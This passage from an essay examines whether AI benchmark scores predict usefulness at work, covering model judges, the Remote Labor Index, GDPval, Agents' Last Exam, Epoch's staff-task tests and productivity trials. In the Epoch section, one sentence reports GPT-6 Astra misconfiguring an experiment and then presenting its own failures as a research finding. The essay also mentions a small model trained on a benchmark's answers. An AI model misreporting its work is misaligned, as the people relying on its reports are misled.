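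The human ratings also give unreliable averages for each occupation. The test has about 15 ratings per occupation, and when the researchers split them in half, the two halves barely agreed (an estimated reliability of 0.093, where 1 is perfect). The audit shows that the judges disagree with the workers about occupations, but it has too few ratings to show which occupations the AI responses were good enough for.

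### What calibration can repair

If a judge is consistently too harsh, its scores can be adjusted to match people's ratings. Lyu and Thompson did this and removed almost all of the error in the average. But the adjusted scores of even the best judge explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Someone who guessed the average rating for every response would typically be off by 1.94 points, and using the best judge's adjusted scores would reduce that to 1.85.

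The 8.5% figure may understate how well judges detect true quality, because each response has a single rating and another worker might have rated it differently. No judge could predict these differences between workers, and the data can't show how large they are.

The researchers also adjusted the judges to predict the share of acceptable responses directly, which reduced the overall error to 0.1 percentage points or less. But predicting a constant pass rate without using the judges did about equally well, because the workers' ratings had supplied the right rate.

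A judge's scores might still make estimates from a small number of human ratings more precise. But if the judge explains 8.5% of the variation, 100 human ratings combined with its scores are at most as precise as about 109 human ratings alone. In Lyu and Thompson's tests, the typical gain in precision was zero.

### Comparing models and counting usable outputs

Comparisons between models can survive many of these problems. If a judge marks everything three points too low, every model loses three points and their order stays the same. Random mistakes also matter less as the number of tasks grows. Suppose people would prefer model A's briefing to model B's 60% of the time, and a judge identifies the better briefing 63% of the time. It would choose A in 52.6% of comparisons:

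*0.6 × 0.63 + 0.4 × 0.37 = 0.526*

A would still be ahead, but its lead would shrink from 20 points to about 5, and distinguishing that lead from chance would take roughly 1,400 comparisons. The judge would rank the models correctly but get the size of the gap badly wrong.

The comparison fails if the judge's mistakes depend on which model wrote the briefing. If the judge came from the same company as B and chose B's briefing 75% of the time when it was better, it would choose A in only 47.8% of comparisons, and B would win. OpenAI's experience with its GPT-5 grader suggests this is a realistic worry. A comparison is therefore more convincing when judges from several companies agree and people have checked some of the verdicts.

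A claim such as "70% of outputs are usable" is much harder to support with a model judge, because it depends directly on the scale. The median judge in Lyu and Thompson's audit accepted 17 percentage points fewer responses than the workers did. The claim needs a stated threshold and ratings from people who would use the work, though not necessarily thousands of ratings. If the agency's managers rated 100 randomly chosen briefings and accepted 70, the 95% margin of error would be about nine percentage points. Rating the briefings would take one person at least two and a half working weeks at the pace of GDPval's graders, which was more than an hour each.

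## Whether benchmark scores predict results at work

Few employers could ask their managers to rate a hundred briefings every time a company releases a new model. A quicker test would be a good substitute if its scores predicted the managers' ratings, even if its tasks were nothing like writing a briefing. Similarly, a law firm could choose a model by its LegalBench score if the models that scored best also drafted the most usable contracts.

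*Predictive validity* is psychologists' term for the degree to which test scores predict an outcome people care about. It is the best defence of component scores. Results at work already reflect real conditions and whole work products, so showing that scores predict those results avoids most of the arguments about whether the test itself includes them. This defence requires data on results from the kind of work the employer has in mind.

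### Lessons from hiring tests

Psychologists have spent decades comparing people's scores on hiring tests with how well they do the job. In *A Meta-Analysis of Work Sample Test Validity*, Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005) combined studies of work samples, tests in which people perform part of the job, such as repairing a machine. They found an average correlation of 0.33 between test scores and job performance, after correcting for the unreliability of performance ratings. Until then, researchers had usually cited a correlation of 0.54.

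A correlation of 0.33 means the test accounts for about 11% of the variation in performance. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, an employer who took the higher scorer of two random applicants would get the better worker about 61% of the time. That advantage is useful when a firm hires hundreds of people, but modest for tests made from the job's own tasks. A benchmark that takes its tasks from real offices therefore also needs evidence that its scores predict performance at work.

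Results about people may not carry over to models. When someone passes a law exam, an employer can assume they have abilities the exam didn't test, such as remembering what a client said the day before. A model might do better than most lawyers on the exam and still lack that ability. Models can also memorise a published test on a scale that no applicant could match. One tiny model beat the leaders on HELM Lite after training on the answers.

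A hiring study can also include thousands of people, and the next applicant will probably resemble them. There are far fewer models to study, and many are versions of one another. The model an employer is considering is usually newer and stronger than any in the data, so a relationship between benchmark scores and results at work that held for earlier models might not hold for it.

### Whether scores on different benchmarks move together

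Data on results at work are scarce, so researchers have more often studied whether scores on some benchmarks predict scores on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed about 100 public models. A single underlying dimension accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in the models' scores on standard benchmarks, and three dimensions for about 97%. They could also predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from its scores on simpler tests.

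More recent evidence also suggests that models tend to improve at many things together. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) analyzed over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O*NET. They found that progress was mostly continuous and broad, with little sign of abrupt jumps confined to narrow sets of tasks. A better score on one set of text tasks is therefore some reason to expect better work on others.

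But a strong relationship across a hundred models, many of them weak, is much less useful for choosing between the best few. How the top models rank depends on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down an index that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

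Model rankings can also differ between tests of the same subject. Mercor, which builds tests with professionals from various fields, wrote new tasks in the style of GDPval and scored models on both sets.

| Model | Original GDPval tasks | Mercor's new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
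| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 is last of the five on the original tasks and first on the new ones. The rank correlation between the columns is −0.2, so the original scores did not help predict these models' order on very similar work. One possible reason is that the original tasks have been public since 2025 and some developers may have tuned their models to them. The comparison is limited because four of the five original scores are within 1.5 points of one another, and all five models are from the top of the new list. A full range of models would probably show a positive correlation.

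A high correlation between test scores and results at work doesn't give the success rate at work. Suppose five models score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a test, and that 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of their briefings are usable. The correlation is 1, and it would still be 1 if 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% of the briefings were usable. To predict a new model's success rate from its score, someone has to measure the rate directly for at least some other models, and the relationship has to hold for the new one. With only five models, the correlation is also very uncertain. An observed value of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.28 to 0.99.

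### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closer to measuring success at paid work than most benchmarks do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled its 240 projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. Each project includes the written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover.

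The professionals needed an average of 28.9 hours per project (median 11.5), and the median price was $200. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories. The team left out physical work, work that involves dealing with clients, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), and work that graders couldn't easily inspect in a web browser.

Human graders compare the AI's files with the professional's. A project counts as a success if the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and "would be accepted by a reasonable client as the commissioned work". The *automation rate* is the share of projects that meet this standard. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

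The best agent on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. According to Scale Labs' public leaderboard for the benchmark, 45.6% of failed projects were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete, though a project could have more than one fault. The few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

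Scale Labs reports that graders, voting in threes on each project, agreed 94.4% of the time. When almost every project fails, agreement is high even by chance, so two graders who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The figure is good evidence that most of the early work was obviously inadequate, but it doesn't show how well graders agree about borderline cases, which become more common as models improve.

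### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The rate has risen quickly. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced a stronger version of Fable. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures as 41.3% for that version, about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

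The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects changes in the test setup as well as better models. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety raised the limit to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and let agents work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second AI that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. These changes bring the test closer to how a business would use an agent, but they make it hard to tell how much of the rise came from the models.

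The budget also matters to a client who always tries Fable 5 first and hires a freelancer if it fails. If every attempt cost the full $150, this approach would save money only on projects priced above about $950 ($150 divided by 0.158), well over the average price of $633. Most attempts cost less than the limit, but the client would also need time to check the work. The RLI's own measure of cost savings, *autoflation*, omits the checking and the money spent on failed attempts, because it is calculated as if buyers always chose the cheapest version that works.

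The human standard is a little unfair to the models because each professional's deliverable is in the dataset for having completed the project. A second freelancer with the same brief would presumably fall short of it sometimes, so a perfect score isn't the right benchmark for a typical person. A real client could also have asked the AI for changes. However, the grading could favor the models, since graders only imagine what a client would accept and don't have to use the ring design or run the advertisement.

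### A judge that ranked the models correctly

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human graders with an automated judge, which opened both sets of files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted the judge's threshold until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models was close to the human graders' rate of 3.3%, then used it on two newer models.

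| Model | Human graders | Automated judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge's ranking correlated at 0.90 with the human ranking, but the judge overstated the new models' success rates by a factor of two or three. In practice, a high correlation between rankings does not rule out large errors in the rates themselves. This is worse than having a judge that is always too generous, because the adjustment worked for the models the team used to make it but failed for the next ones, and it might well fail again for later models.

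GPT-5.5's bathroom redesign may help explain the failure. Its picture of the finished room looked good because an image generator made it, but the 3D model that the picture was meant to show was crude and had no textures. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to notice this, and the Center for AI Safety points out that AI agents are still weak at operating the software needed to do this.

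### Why success rates differ between work benchmarks

The same models do much better on some other benchmarks that also use professional tasks. The table includes APEX-Agents, which tests multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. The APEX-Agents results come from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

| Model | Another work benchmark | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 39% on GDPval, judged by experts | 1.7% |
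| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% on GDPval's tasks, as scored by Mercor | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% on GDPval's tasks, as scored by Mercor | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5% on APEX-Agents | 21.3% |

Opus 4.8 beat Fable 5 on GDPval's original tasks but completed about half as many of the RLI's freelance projects. Fable 5 also did better on Mercor's new tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes a similar split between their successors. Fable 5.2 improved a great deal on the RLI, while Opus 5.5 stayed slightly ahead on GDPval-AA, where a judge compares the finished work.

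Within the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Length may therefore not explain why success rates are lower on the RLI than on GDPval, even though RLI projects take people several times as long. Agents couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art and coding work in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

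The type of work probably matters more. Much of the RLI consists of 3D models, video, architecture and graphic design. GDPval includes some of this work but has more documents and spreadsheets, which models handle better. A freelance project may also need several files that match each other. About 15% of the early failures involved inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

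Whether the RLI or GDPval is more realistic depends on the kind of work. An environmental agency can learn little from the RLI's average about how well AI would write briefings on heating subsidies, because even in October 2025 some of the few successes were in report writing. GDPval's tasks are closer to a briefing, but its win rates have their own problems.

In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expected progress on all three to accompany real usefulness, but concluded that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to show that AI could automate a digital profession. For example, RLI projects come with a complete brief and every necessary file, which a freelancer often has to get from the client first.

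### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark of long tasks, shows a similar gap between its scores and those on ordinary tests. More than 250 experts submitted projects they had already completed. The tasks cover 55 fields, defined with the help of O*NET, and most require an agent to use professional software as well as write code. GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of command-line work, but below 50% on the new benchmark's easiest tier and under 10% on its hardest.

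Sun and colleagues wanted programs to grade the work, so each task needs a result that a program can check. They give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of a task they would reject, because it has no objective target. They would accept a task that asks the agent to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the copy with the original. Clients often want a new game, so the benchmark covers long tasks better than it covers open-ended ones.

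Agents have since improved a lot. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of the 122 public tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Its average score, which gives credit for partly correct work, was 77.4%, so the average would badly mislead an employer who needed the whole task done. The top six models passed between 50 and 56 tasks, a small spread given the scoring defects that *Veritas* found in the benchmark, though the new version may have fixed some of them.

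A little evidence suggests that long-task benchmarks agree with one another. Claude Opus 5.5 finished one task ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam and roughly one project ahead on the RLI, but both models' success rates were about twice as high on Agents' Last Exam as on the RLI. Sun and colleagues suggest that an agent that passes Agents' Last Exam would be ready for sustained, valuable work in the profession. Testing this prediction would require putting agents that pass to work.

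### One employer's own tasks

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. It had first proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly and periodically checking how well AI does them, and one of its researchers began with his own job. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye extended this to tasks such as graphic design and research planning, which they graded by the standards they expect of employees.

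Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected every task or sent it back for changes if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then wrongly presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

The results were similar for the next generation of models. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard. Two of them ranked highest on Epoch's capabilities index, so even the highest scores on it didn't mean that Epoch could leave a model to do these tasks unsupervised.

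The tests understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops each task once AI can do it will always consist of tasks that AI can't do yet. Those tasks are useful for tracking progress, but measuring how much of the job is already automated requires a list that includes the solved tasks.

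Epoch's experience also shows that the value of AI can change suddenly even when its quality improves steadily. A rise from 50% to 65% of requirements met may save an employee some editing. If a further rise brings one type of task up to an acceptable standard, the employer can give that type of task to AI. This may partly explain why the RLI's automation rate jumped in 2026, although Mertens and colleagues found gradual progress on text tasks.

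### What AI adds to a worker

The RLI and Epoch's tests measure what AI does without human help. Most employers also want to know how much more their staff can do with it, which unaided success doesn't reliably predict. A model that never finishes a job unaided may still save a worker hours of searching, while one that does half of its jobs perfectly may save no time because working out which jobs are bad takes as long as doing the work.

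Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times. The assistant suggested replies during chats, which the agents could use, change or ignore. Access to it raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. The gain was around 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality.

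The company didn't assign access at random, but it introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with similar agents who were still waiting. This makes the study fairly strong evidence about that assistant in that workplace. The assistant used a version of GPT-3, which would do very badly on any work benchmark of 2026, but it still helped the agents. A low score for a model working alone is therefore weak evidence that the model can't help a person.

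The research group METR found the opposite with stronger models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), it recruited 16 developers who knew their projects well and collected 246 tasks that they needed to do anyway. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced their time by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

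The study's participants were sixteen experts working on familiar code, so its results may not apply to typical programmers, and the tools they used are now out of date. Their mistaken beliefs about whether AI sped them up may be the more lasting result. If experienced developers can be wrong about this, surveys that ask workers how many hours AI saves them should be read with a good deal of caution, as should EconEvals' simulated time savings.

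METR ran a second trial with newer tools and reported the results in 2026. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these estimates of the time saved unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore probably missed much of the work where AI helps most.

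None of these trials tests whether benchmarks predict results at work. Each compares work done with AI to work done without it, where the AI was either one assistant or whichever tools the developers preferred at the time. To find out whether a higher score goes with a larger gain, researchers would have to vary the model while keeping the work the same. Comparing the customer-support study with METR's can't answer that question, because the jobs, the staff and the way people used AI also differed.

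### A study that would settle the matter

In a good study, researchers would choose the benchmark scores and publish their predictions before anyone saw results from the workplace. Otherwise, with so many benchmarks available, somebody could search afterwards for one that happened to fit. Researchers should also make predictions from simple alternatives, such as each model's release date and a general capabilities index, because a law firm doesn't need LegalBench to predict contract drafting if release dates predict it at least as well.

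The study would need many models, including some mediocre ones, all doing the same kinds of work in the same workplaces. The environmental agency could take part by randomly assigning its incoming briefing requests to models. Some models would write the briefing alone, others would help an analyst, and analysts would write a third set without AI for comparison. Managers who didn't know how each briefing was written would decide whether to accept it, and the agency would record the hours spent on corrections and any mistakes found later.

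Twenty models would be a reasonable start but would leave a lot of uncertainty. A correlation of 0.6 across twenty independent models would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.8, and real models are not fully independent. If managers rated 100 briefings from each model and spent an hour on each, the ratings alone would take one person about a year. Several agencies could share the work, which would also show whether the relationship held across offices.

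Companies would have replaced most of the models by the time the results came out. The researchers could prepare for this by fitting the relationship between scores and acceptance rates on the older models, then testing it on models released during the study. They should report both how far the predicted acceptance rates were from the real ones and how well the rankings agreed, since the RLI's automated judge would have passed a test of ranking alone.

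The hardest part might be getting people to work without AI for the comparison. METR's developers avoided doing so even though they were being paid, and an agency with a deadline may also refuse to give up AI. Researchers could instead give every analyst an AI model and vary only which model each one gets. This wouldn't measure the total benefit of AI, but it could show whether the models with higher scores helped more.
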